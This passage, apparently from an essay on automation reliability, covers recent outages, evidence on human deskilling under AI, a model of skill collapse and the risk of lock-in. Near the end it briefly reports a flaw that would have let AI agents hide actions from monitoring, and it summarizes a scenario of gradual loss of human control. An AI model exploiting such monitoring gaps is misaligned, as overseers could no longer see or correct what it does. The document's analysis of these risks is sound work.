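Defective servers could handle either of the first two loads, and sound servers could handle all three. Only defective servers facing both problems would fail. If ten failed, the remaining 76 would each have to carry 1.11 units, too much even for a sound server.

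The real gateway failed in a similar way. Microsoft's traffic management system moved users from failed servers to healthy ones, which then failed too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which covers a later version of the report, applies that figure only to North America. Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of regional units to keep a failure in one from reaching the others, but a separate fault had disabled this protection.

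Engineers took three hours to establish that the problem was missing servers, not a rise in traffic. When they restarted servers, the backlog of requests overwhelmed the machines again. Microsoft's normal tools for undoing an update could not quickly remove one that was months old. Engineers eventually switched off some of the automatic redirection, then took servers out in groups, restarted them, patched them, restarted them again and gradually let traffic back in. Teams and some other services recovered earlier because they could move to the second gateway. Exchange Online, the email service, could not, according to NDTV Profit's *A Hidden Software Bug From July*.

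This is close to what Perrow described. The Teams switch and the traffic redirection were meant to keep services running, but they helped bring them down. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans to shrink its failure zones and change how Teams traffic responds to failures.

No email was permanently lost, and most office workers can manage a day without it, but hospitals had less time. In Britain the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, GP practices and community services, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Some staff went back to paper records, but hospitals still cancelled some operations, and the outage also disrupted urgent cancer referrals. The Anderson Economic Group estimated the total losses at about $7 billion.

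### The ground stop of 13 November

The next day's failure was in a network that L3Harris owns and operates for the FAA. It carries radar data and radio traffic between controllers and aircraft. The trouble began about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*. The network was receiving around 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which made older equipment unstable. Radio and radar became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres, so the FAA stopped departures across the country until 8:15 p.m. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, which relays these details from the FAA, adds that some frequencies and radar feeds kept working.

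About 3,500 aircraft were in the air at the time, and controllers used what still worked to land them safely. Unlike a water or power supplier, the FAA could also protect people by stopping the service, because planes are safe on the ground.

Officials and companies have explained the flood of messages differently. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress on 1 December that an L3Harris technician had tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. Bedford said the technician returned on 13 November, unaware that the fibre line he was connecting had a fault, and forced the change through, setting off a cascade on the backup copper line. FedScoop quotes his account in *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

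L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says it has asked the manufacturer to change the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new router, says the device worked as the installer had configured it and that nobody has asked for a software update, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). A day after Bedford spoke, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a misconfigured router that had created a loop of data, and he asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris's management of the network.

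These accounts differ mostly over who was at fault, and they could all be partly true. The failure may have required a faulty line, a forced installation and older routers that could not cope with the result.

KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reports that Duffy also told senators his department had thought of El Dorado as a very remote site with little or no effect on national airspace. Technicians had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble, which seemed to support that view, but 68 clean installations are still compatible with a failure rate of about 4%, by the same calculation as for the town's taps. The full conversion involves more than 3,600 routers, so a rate of one serious fault per thousand would mean three or four. The record may not have been clean either, because a router installed in Amarillo, Texas, three weeks earlier also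 seems to have flooded the network on 13 November.

Counts of the cancelled flights range from about 9,000 to nearly 20,000, mainly because they cover different flights and different days. For 13 November alone, the tracking company FlightAware counted 9,132 cancellations of flights within, into or out of the US, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*. The FAA counted 12,462, including 9,082 by major airlines. The major-airline figure is close to FlightAware's total, so the other 3,380 were probably flights by smaller operators that FlightAware left out.

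*US flight cancellations top 17,000 in worst tech-related outage*, in The Straits Times, counts more than 17,000 cancellations over the three days to 15 November. Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, gives "nearly 20,000" with no breakdown, so that figure may cover more than one day. None of these figures isolates the effect of the ground stop. The FAA cautions that the ground stop did not cause every cancellation, and the data firm Cirium estimated that only about 11,000 flights had been due to leave US airports after 4 p.m., fewer than the FAA's total of cancellations for the day.

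### Whether AI was to blame

Neither Microsoft nor the FAA found that AI had caused its outage. Microsoft ruled out AI agents in its first account and AI tools in the later report. Suspicion of AI in the FAA outage was understandable, because days earlier the agency had extended to all 22 regional centres an AI tool that suggests routes and schedules. Duffy said the tool was not to blame, and IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) quotes Bedford as reporting "zero evidence of anything AI-related". The congressional hearings in December pointed to the router installation instead.

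The evidence of a link to AI is stronger for the outage at the National Security Agency (NSA), which lost a classified internal network a few days later. In October, AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations rushed to install patches. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems then failed to restart, including at the NSA. The NSA itself referred to scheduled routine maintenance, which could include patching. Even on Clayton's account, AI only helped to find the flaws, and the hurried patching caused the outage.

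In Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, Senator Mark Warner applies this explanation more widely, attributing the recent disruptions to the pressure to patch quickly. That does not fit the FAA, which was replacing a cable. It is unproven for Microsoft, which has not explained the purpose of its July fix. That fix also came before the October alert. JPMorgan and Apple had outages that week too. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple blamed an internal update, and no published finding connects either outage to AI.

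Hurried patching could become a serious problem. If each patch has a one in a thousand chance of causing an outage, an organisation that installs 20 a month has about a 21% chance of at least one outage in a year. At 100 a month the chance is about 70%, and each patch would be riskier if there were less time to test it. Leaving flaws unpatched is also dangerous, because attackers also use AI to find them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that the pressure to patch quickly could cause more outages, according to Daily Sabah. AI might eventually test patches well enough to reduce the risk, but nobody can count on that yet.

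### The Iberian blackout

When electricity fails, many other services fail with it. At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power. Investigators from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, traced the collapse to excessive voltage and considered it Europe's first blackout of that kind.

Grid operators have to keep voltage within limits, and they rely on some power stations to hold it down by absorbing reactive power. The Spanish government's report of June 2025 found that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled too few of these stations on the day of the blackout, and that those running absorbed less than they should have. In the half hour before the blackout, power began to oscillate across the grid, and the steps operators took to calm this also raised the voltage. Generators then disconnected to avoid damage. Each disconnection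 pushed the voltage higher for those that remained, and the grid collapsed less than half a minute after the first large loss of generation.

As at Microsoft, protective equipment passed the strain on to whatever was still working. But the grid operators had seconds to react instead of hours, so the outcome depended on what they had prepared. Afterwards, Red Eléctrica and the power companies blamed each other, in an argument that resembled the one over the FAA's router.

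Restarting the grid after the blackout took electricity, so engineers used hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power, along with supplies from France and Morocco. Portugal restored its transmission grid at around midnight, and Spain by about four in the morning. In the meantime, hospitals ran on generators, phone masts stopped working as their batteries ran down, and many shops could sell only to people with cash. Backups that people rarely use can be dangerous as well as unreliable. Three members of a family in Galicia died, reportedly from the fumes of a home generator.

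The blackout shows that a physical supply can fail as suddenly as an email service, and that equipment kept ready for a restart can shorten *S* to less than a day. It is not evidence that machines run grids worse than people do, because automation had not replaced the grid's operators.

### Whether automated systems fail less often

These failures count against a machine-run economy only if human-run systems would do better, and often they would not. In 2023, people who ignored procedures damaged the FAA's file. If Bedford is right, software that blocked the installation of a router on a faulty line would have prevented the ground stop. A list of outages also makes automated systems look worse than they are, because ordinary service doesn't make the news.

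Driverless cars allow one of the few direct comparisons between machine and human reliability. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human benchmarks and found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury. But many driverless cars can fail in the same way at once, which human drivers rarely do. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo said that too many cars had requested confirmation from its remote staff at the same time.

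Average reliability can therefore be misleading. Suppose 1,000 towns each run their own waterworks, and each loses its water for one day a year, on different days. That adds up to 1,000 town-days without water a year. If the towns instead share an automated system that fails once in twenty years, cutting off all of them for five days, the average falls to 250 town-days a year. But now suppose every town stores enough water for two days. The stored water fully covers the one-day local failures. When the shared system fails, it runs out after two days, and every town goes without water for the other three, with no neighbouring town able to supply any.

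Researchers would need outage records for the same service before and after automation to find out which kind of system real economies are building. These would have to show how long each failure lasted, how many people it affected at once and which failures shared a cause. Electricity records come closest, because utilities report the average minutes of interruption per customer. But American utilities also publish a version that leaves out "major event days", which matter most for this question.

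Even with perfect records, it would take about 150 years without a nationwide failure to show with 95% confidence that such failures happen less than once in fifty years. Drills can produce results sooner. Netflix deliberately shuts down some of its servers during working hours to check that its service keeps running, and a water company could switch off its control software for an afternoon and time how long its staff take to restore the pressure. This test would measure *S* directly, but not how often the software fails.

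Researchers would also need companies to publish what they learn. Microsoft posted its preliminary report where only account administrators could read it, and outsiders learned the details from its executives and from journalists who had obtained a copy.

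## What happens to human skill when machines take over

A waterworks that loses its software can recover faster if the staff still know how to run the pumps, but they get hardly any practice when the software is reliable. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on automated industrial plants and aircraft.

Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable. But they can't automate everything, so they keep operators to watch the system and to take over when it fails to handle a situation. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both jobs. An operator who seldom controls a process by hand becomes clumsy at it and loses the sense of how the process responds. Yet operators have to take over when something unusual has happened, which is when the job takes more skill than usual. Watching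 the system is also hard, because experiments on attention had shown that even motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm stops working.

More reliable machines give operators less practice at handling emergencies. If a town's software fails badly enough to need an operator about once a year, someone with a thirty-year career will handle about thirty real emergencies. If that happens once in fifty years, more than half of all operators will retire without having seen one. Bainbridge therefore suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training. She also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it by hand, which their successors would never do.

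### Losing a skill, never learning it and leaving it unused

Deskilling is losing a skill through disuse after a machine takes over the work. Never-skilling, a term from medical education, is failing to acquire a skill because a machine already does the work. People may also have a skill and choose not to use it, like a driver who knows the way but follows the satnav.

The difference affects *S*, the time a substitute takes. An operator who ran the town's pumps for twenty years and stopped five years ago might need a few days to get back up to standard. Someone who joined after the software arrived might need a year of training. An operator who just prefers the software can take over immediately, though their skill will fade if it goes unused for long enough.

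People easily confuse losing a skill with never having learned it. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the two co-pilots had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. At least part of what they lacked was therefore a skill they had never acquired, although people often cite the accident as an example of deskilling.

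### Pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who kept thinking about the flight while the automation flew did better at these tasks.

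*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) reported less reassuring results for hand flying. In a simulator, 126 airline pilots flew a precise landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. The two results are compatible, since a pilot could keep the basic skill but lose some precision. Neither study followed the same pilots for years, so neither directly measured how much skill anyone had lost.

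Flying became much safer during the decades when airlines automated their cockpits. Passengers have gained more from the automation and the other improvements that came with it than they have lost from any decline in pilots' skill.

### Doctors looking for polyps

The most direct evidence on AI and deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor, the endoscopist, passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Detection software marks anything on the screen that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

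In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that helps doctors find polyps during colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648. The 19 endoscopists had 28 years of experience on average, so the fall can't be explained by doctors never having learned to find adenomas unaided.

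Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives several reasons for caution about the study. The study was observational, and it does not make clear how the researchers selected the later patients or report how long the doctors spent looking. The two groups of patients also differed, although one difference makes the result look stronger. The later group included more men (45% against 38%), who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have gone up. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. But the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, and these matter most for preventing cancer.

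In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues report a Norwegian trial that tested what happens after AI software is taken away. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
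|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first, so the trial found neither deskilling nor lasting improvement. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, and suggest that any loss may be temporary. If they are right, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully when working without the software.

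The trial does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The software had not helped these doctors, perhaps because some of them disliked it, and any who ignored it could not have become dependent on it. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. The last phase also took months, so its average results could have obscured a brief decline after the software was removed.

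*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) contradicts the Polish result more directly. It studied a Japanese centre that had the software in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors worked both with and without it, much as the Polish doctors did. Across 4,712 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2023, detection without the software did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand kept improving even without help, and the others stayed about the same. The study included 53 endoscopists, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

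This evidence has weaknesses too. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the study covered one centre and no beginners, and that some of the researchers had developed the software. Although the researchers had matched patients in the two groups, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without the software and 16 with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura attributes the gap to small numbers and probably to unmeasured differences between the patients. Such differences could also have affected the comparison over time.

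For beginners, the software may even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with it and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the doctors who had trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. They also spent about a minute longer looking, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to be thorough. But there were only six doctors, and they were not randomly assigned, so the difference could reflect the individual doctors rather than their training.

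Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the Polish result as an early signal rather than proof, which seems right. Even if the fall in unaided detection is real, patients as a group could still benefit from the software. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which it raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. If unaided detection then dropped by six points, to 30.7%, average detection would still be higher than before as long as the software was working in more than 43% of examinations. But if the software brings no improvement, as with the experienced Norwegian doctors, any deskilling would be a pure loss.

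### What people learn with AI

Most of the evidence on never-skilling comes from experiments that give some learners AI and later test everyone without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews these experiments, which have mixed results.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about a thousand high-school students to practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary version did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without it. Another group used a version that gave hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better in practice, and the researchers detected no loss on the exam.

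Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 mostly junior programmers who were learning to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it. The AI did not make them significantly faster.

In trials with 1,222 participants in total, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that AI helped people while they used it but lowered their later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average AI user would score at about the 34th percentile of people who had worked without it. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

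In a supervised experiment with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an AI assistant raised people's later scores without it by 0.27 standard deviations. This put the average participant who had used the assistant at about the 61st percentile of the other group. Most of the gain was still there a week later.

How people used the AI may explain much of this disagreement. Contractor and Reyes found that people who asked the assistant to explain things gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern in screen recordings, where programmers who handed over the work learned less than those who stayed involved. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues (2026), 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI commented on their attempts, and they improved by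 almost one standard deviation. These results fit research on learning, which finds that the effort of remembering, checking and correcting is part of how people acquire a skill, so an AI that removes this effort can also keep them from learning.

But in most of these experiments people chose how to use the AI, and those who ask for explanations may already be more motivated or more able. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning the kind of help, which makes their result the best evidence that design matters. More effort is not always better, either. Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. The odds of revising their work were roughly three times as high for students who received direct suggestions as for those who received only questions to reflect on.

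Students outside experiments often use AI in the riskier way. Fan describes Anthropic's analysis of 574,740 student conversations. In nearly half, students gave an instruction and took the result with little further engagement. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) examined 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform and found that students spent less time on problems AI could solve after ChatGPT's release. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered but rose on unsupervised ones. That looks like never-skilling, but other things changed in the same years. Fan concludes that no evidence yet shows whether AI is eroding learning across a whole population.

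People can also fail to learn a skill because nobody hires them as beginners. Fan cites early evidence that firms adopting AI are hiring fewer junior staff. If AI does a beginner's work, an employer has less reason to pay beginners, and ten years later few people may have become experts. A better AI tutor would only partly solve this, because some skills take years of real work to learn.

### A model of skill collapse

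Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to argue that a society's skills could collapse suddenly as AI improves, and that it could hardly get them back. In the model, *H* is human skill and *K* is the AI's skill, both on a scale from 0 to 1. *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to the AI (it has nothing to do with the length of an outage, which had the same letter earlier). If everyone delegates equally, the equations are:

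d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *D*)

The first equation describes learning and forgetting. People learn at a rate set by α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves. Learning is slow for beginners, fastest for people with about half of full skill, and slow again near mastery. The small number ε (0.01) allows people with no skill to start learning. Forgetting depends on β and gets faster as people delegate more.

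In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and also when others are delegating. Delegation and skill loss reinforce each other, because people who delegate lose skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison.

The result depends on where people start. With *K* = 0.9 and γ = δ = 0.5, delegation grows when γ(*K* − *H*) + δ*D* is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

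- If people start with a skill of 0.8 and delegate 10% of their tasks, this is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, so delegation grows.
- If they start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2%, it is −0.025 + 0.01 = −0.015, so delegation shrinks.

With the same AI, the first society goes on to lose its skills and the second keeps them.

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people with random differences, who started with an average skill of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their tasks. The table shows their skill at the end of the simulation.

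| Skill of the AI (*K*) | Remaining human skill (*H*) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

The fall is steepest near 0.85, which Park and colleagues call the critical threshold. They found it by simulation rather than deriving it from the equations, in which a fully skilled society that delegates nothing is stable for any *K* below 1. With other settings, the threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92. They describe it as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested with long-term data. If the threshold is real, AI has already crossed it. By their conversion of test scores, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, although doing well on an exam is easier than doing the job.

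### Whether lost skill would come back

Park and colleagues write that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Their own equation does not support this. If people stop delegating altogether, *D* is zero and the forgetting term disappears. The time to get from no skill to half of full skill is then

[ln(0.51/0.5) − ln(0.01)] / 1.01α ≈ 4.6/α

With α at 0.05, as in the simulations, recovery takes about 92 units of time. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000, which equals 1/(αε). That calculation assumes people keep learning at a complete beginner's pace, but in the model they learn faster as they improve. The main text gives 78 units for a similar recovery, which is much closer to 92.

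Whether 92 units is a long time depends on the unit. If the unit is a week, it is less than two years. Park and colleagues also fitted the model to national mathematics scores and got an α of 0.013. If the unit there is a year, recovery from nothing would take about 350 years. But every child starts with no knowledge of mathematics, and most reach the tested level by fifteen, so this figure can't describe how fast people learn with teachers and books. Forgetting is also very slow in the same fit. With a β of 0.004, people would lose only 4% of their skill after a decade of complete delegation, and they could regain it in about eight years.

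The loss of skill would be close to permanent only if people learned extremely slowly or kept delegating. They might well keep delegating, because nobody has much reason to relearn a job that a machine does well. If the machine broke down for good, people would have to start learning again, but a town with two days of stored water could not wait 92 weeks for them to recover the skill.

The data behind the model are thin. For each of four areas, Park and colleagues took one observed decline and one length of time and calculated the β that connects them. Any decline would produce some β, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the equations are right, and the paper acknowledges this. Several of the declines are also doubtful:

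- For pilots, the model treats the 38% who failed a task as a 38% fall in average skill over a twenty-year career. Park and colleagues also cite *Flying the Needles* in support of the claim that pilots' motor skills last, although its full title refers to automation eroding them.
- The figure for students comes from Bastani and colleagues, whose students were still learning. They learned less than the others and had not forgotten what they once knew.
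- The figure for endoscopists comes from the Polish study and implies a loss of 2% a week. After five months of complete reliance on the software, skill would be down by about a third. The experienced doctors in Norway used it for roughly that long and their results hardly changed, though they never handed over the whole search.

The fit to mathematics scores is a more serious test because it uses 102 results from 15 countries, and the model matches them closely with only three parameters. But the fit uses the spread of the internet as a proxy for delegation, and being online is very different from having a machine do one's mathematics. Park and colleagues accept that these data cannot show what caused the scores to change.

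### How much practice would be enough

Despite these problems, the model is useful for thinking about practice. Park and colleagues tested a rule that people must do a fixed share of their tasks without AI. With *K* at 0.9, average skill ended at 0.16 without the rule, 0.31 with 20% practice and 0.53 with 40%. They correctly describe the 20% result as preserving 92% more skill, but 0.31 is still less than a third of full skill, and a pilot or surgeon at that level would be no use in an emergency. Random breakdowns also helped, because they forced people to practise. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, average skill rose from 0.13 to 0.35.

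The FAA already encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand when they are not too busy. Colonoscopy centres could similarly switch off the software for some examinations and measure what doctors find. Some patients would lose the benefit of the software during their examinations, so this makes most sense where the software helps least.

Average skill can also be misleading, because an average of 0.3 could mean either that everyone is bad at the job or that three people in ten are excellent and the rest can't do it at all. The second society would be much better prepared to run its waterworks by hand. Spreading practice evenly, as the rule does, may therefore be an inefficient way to keep a reserve of skill.

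### Skills that people can afford to lose

People have lost many skills without suffering for it. Few can shoe a horse or make candles, and hardly anyone wants to spend a childhood learning how. In the model, too, a calculator does little harm because it takes over only a narrow range of tasks. People can also put the time they save into something more useful. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills and found that total skill could rise slightly when people moved their effort from one to the other, but this benefit disappeared once AI was good at both.

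The reply is convincing for most skills, but it assumes that the replacement will keep working or that people can wait while someone relearns the old method. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 2000s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it pointless. The academy brought it back about a decade later, partly out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. Losing that skill matters little to a hiker, but a warship's crew might need it without warning.

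People may also need to keep some skills to check the machine, which can be wrong even if it never breaks down. Sánchez describes experiments in which readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A doctor who cannot find polyps unaided is unlikely to notice the ones that the software misses. Similarly, a water engineer who no longer knows roughly how much chlorine the town should need would probably miss a wrong dose.

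### Which skills to keep, and in how many people

A society could sort its essential skills by how soon it would need them.

| Skill | How soon people would need it | What would keep it available |
|---|---|---|
| Checking what the machine does | All the time | People who still do some of the work unaided |
| Running pumps by hand or restarting a power grid | Hours or days | People who practise regularly and live nearby |
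| Repairing or rewriting control software | Days or weeks | Specialists who do this for a living |
| Making pumps or designing a new plant | Months or years | Teachers, good records and a few working factories |

Written instructions help most with the skills in the last row, where people have time to study them, and would help much less when a main bursts at night.

How many people a town needs in reserve depends partly on how well they have kept their skills. Suppose the town needs two operators to run its waterworks by hand, and each person in the reserve has a 70% chance of being both reachable and competent on the day. A reserve of two gives the town a 49% chance of having enough operators, a reserve of four gives it 92%, and a reserve of six gives it 99%. If lack of practice lowers each person's chance to 40%, a reserve of six gives only a 77% chance. The town would then need fourteen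 people to get back to 99%, so keeping people in practice can be cheaper than adding staff.

The number of trained people needed also depends on how many towns could fail together. If a thousand such towns lost their software at different times, a few travelling crews could help each in turn. If they all relied on the same software and it failed everywhere at once, each would need its own six people, or 6,000 in total. With 20,000 residents in each town, that is three people in every 10,000. Even if long outages required several shifts and other services needed their own reserves, most people would never have to learn these skills.

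These people would also retire. If each served twenty years, the towns would have to train 300 replacements a year to keep the number at 6,000. After the first generation, none of the teachers would have run a waterworks by hand as their ordinary job, which was Bainbridge's worry. The trainees would need to practice on real pumps, and while they did, residents would sometimes get a less steady water supply than the software could have provided.

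## When a system becomes too costly to switch off

Trained operators also let a town switch off software that still works but looks dangerous. Without them, the town may never dare to do so. This is an example of lock-in, in which leaving an arrangement would be so disruptive or expensive that the option to leave no longer affects decisions.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply this idea to whole economies. Their paper is mostly about rivalry between states, but one short part describes how people could lose control of AI without any machine seizing it. The argument has five steps:

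1. Firms and public bodies hand decisions to AI one at a time. Each handover saves time or money, and those who refuse fall behind their competitors.
2. The old way of working closes, and people lose the skills it required.
3. The automated work becomes too fast and complex for people to follow, so managing it takes still more AI.
4. Essential services come to rely on these systems, and switching them off would cut off people's livelihoods.
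5. People still have the right to switch them off, but they no longer use it.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare an economy that depends on machines to a power grid, which nobody can shut down without immense disruption. They describe how this dependence could develop but do not measure how far it has gone in any industry.

### Delegating work and closing the old method

Competition pushes firms to delegate work to automated systems. Suppose automated scheduling saves each of ten haulage companies 2% of its costs. A company that refuses it must charge more or earn less. Each company that automates closes its dispatch office, which does little harm while the others still employ dispatchers it could hire. Once the tenth office closes, none of the companies employs any dispatchers. Each company's decision was sensible on its own, but none of them considered that closing its office would make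 it harder for the others to go back to human dispatchers.

Competition is weaker in some of the most essential services. A waterworks has no competitors, so a council can refuse to automate it if residents accept higher bills. Armed forces have less choice. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a government that removed AI from its military would leave the country outmatched.

Firms sometimes take back work they have handed to machines. In 2024 the payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and that the company was hiring people again. Klarna could do this because many people still knew how to answer customers' questions, and nobody was in danger while it hired them.

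Firms can choose how abruptly to stop using an old method. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform over one weekend. The platform failed, up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts, and the bank took until December to return to normal. Moving customers in small groups would have exposed fewer of them to the fault, but the bank would have had to pay for two platforms for longer, and firms often automate to avoid that kind of expense.

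Sienicki and Sienicki suggest judging delegation by whether people can reverse it in practice. They think this can remain possible even when people depend on a system, because independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested procedures can make an interruption less damaging.

### Speed and complexity as limits on control

People can stop many things they do not understand. A train passenger can pull the emergency handle without knowing how the brakes work, but controlling a system well takes more. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some way of changing the outcome, or approval becomes a formality.

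The American trading firm Knight Capital had the authority and the means to stop its software, but not enough time. It had installed new code on seven of its eight servers, and when the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth began sending unintended orders. Staff did not know the cause and removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

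Sienicki and Sienicki break such an intervention into four parts: detecting a problem, understanding it, deciding what to do and acting. They add that people need not finish one part before starting the next, since automatic limits can act on a warning sign before anyone understands it. American stock exchanges, for example, normally halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7% in a day, whatever the reason.

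The number of decisions also limits how much people can check. Suppose a town's water software makes 10,000 decisions a day, and an engineer can properly check a random 200 of them. If a fault spoils ten decisions a day, the engineer has about an 18% chance of finding one on the first day and a 76% chance within a week. That may be good enough for a fault that slowly wastes water. But if a single decision could poison the supply, the engineer would have only a 2% chance of checking that decision.

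Limiting what the software can do is a better protection against that danger. The town could fit a dosing valve that cannot release an unsafe amount of chlorine, whatever command the software sends. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend restricted permissions and independent authorisation for the same reason. These measures keep the system's activity within limits that people can assess, so nobody has to review every action.

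Some faults give no obvious warning. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a lender that uses an AI model to decide who gets credit. The lender starts serving a new group of customers, and the model's decisions about them get steadily worse. The model still scores every application on time, so monitors that look for outages don't detect the problem. Shelby calls this silent degradation. To notice it, the lender has to compare the model's predictions with what happens to the loans.

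AI agents could also evade monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

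Frequent updates can also outpace evaluation. If an operator updates its software every month and evaluators need three months to assess a version, the public will always be using a version that nobody has finished assessing. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this is not necessarily unsafe, because existing restrictions may already cover the change. The operator can also delay the update. Human oversight can therefore keep up with a machine-run economy, but only if firms give up some speed, which they will be reluctant to do when they are competing.

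### What it costs to stop

Suppose a service is worth 100 a day and takes 30 days to replace. If a fallback provides 80% of that value, people lose 20 a day while they wait, so switching the service off costs 600. If the fallback provides only 10%, they lose 90 a day, or 2,700 in total.

If leaving the system running could cause a loss of 10,000, stopping it is worthwhile when the chance of that loss multiplied by 10,000 is greater than the cost of stopping. The table also shows what happens if replacing the service takes 120 days.

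| Share that the fallback covers | Days to replace the service | Cost of stopping | Chance of harm above which stopping pays |
|---|---|---|---|
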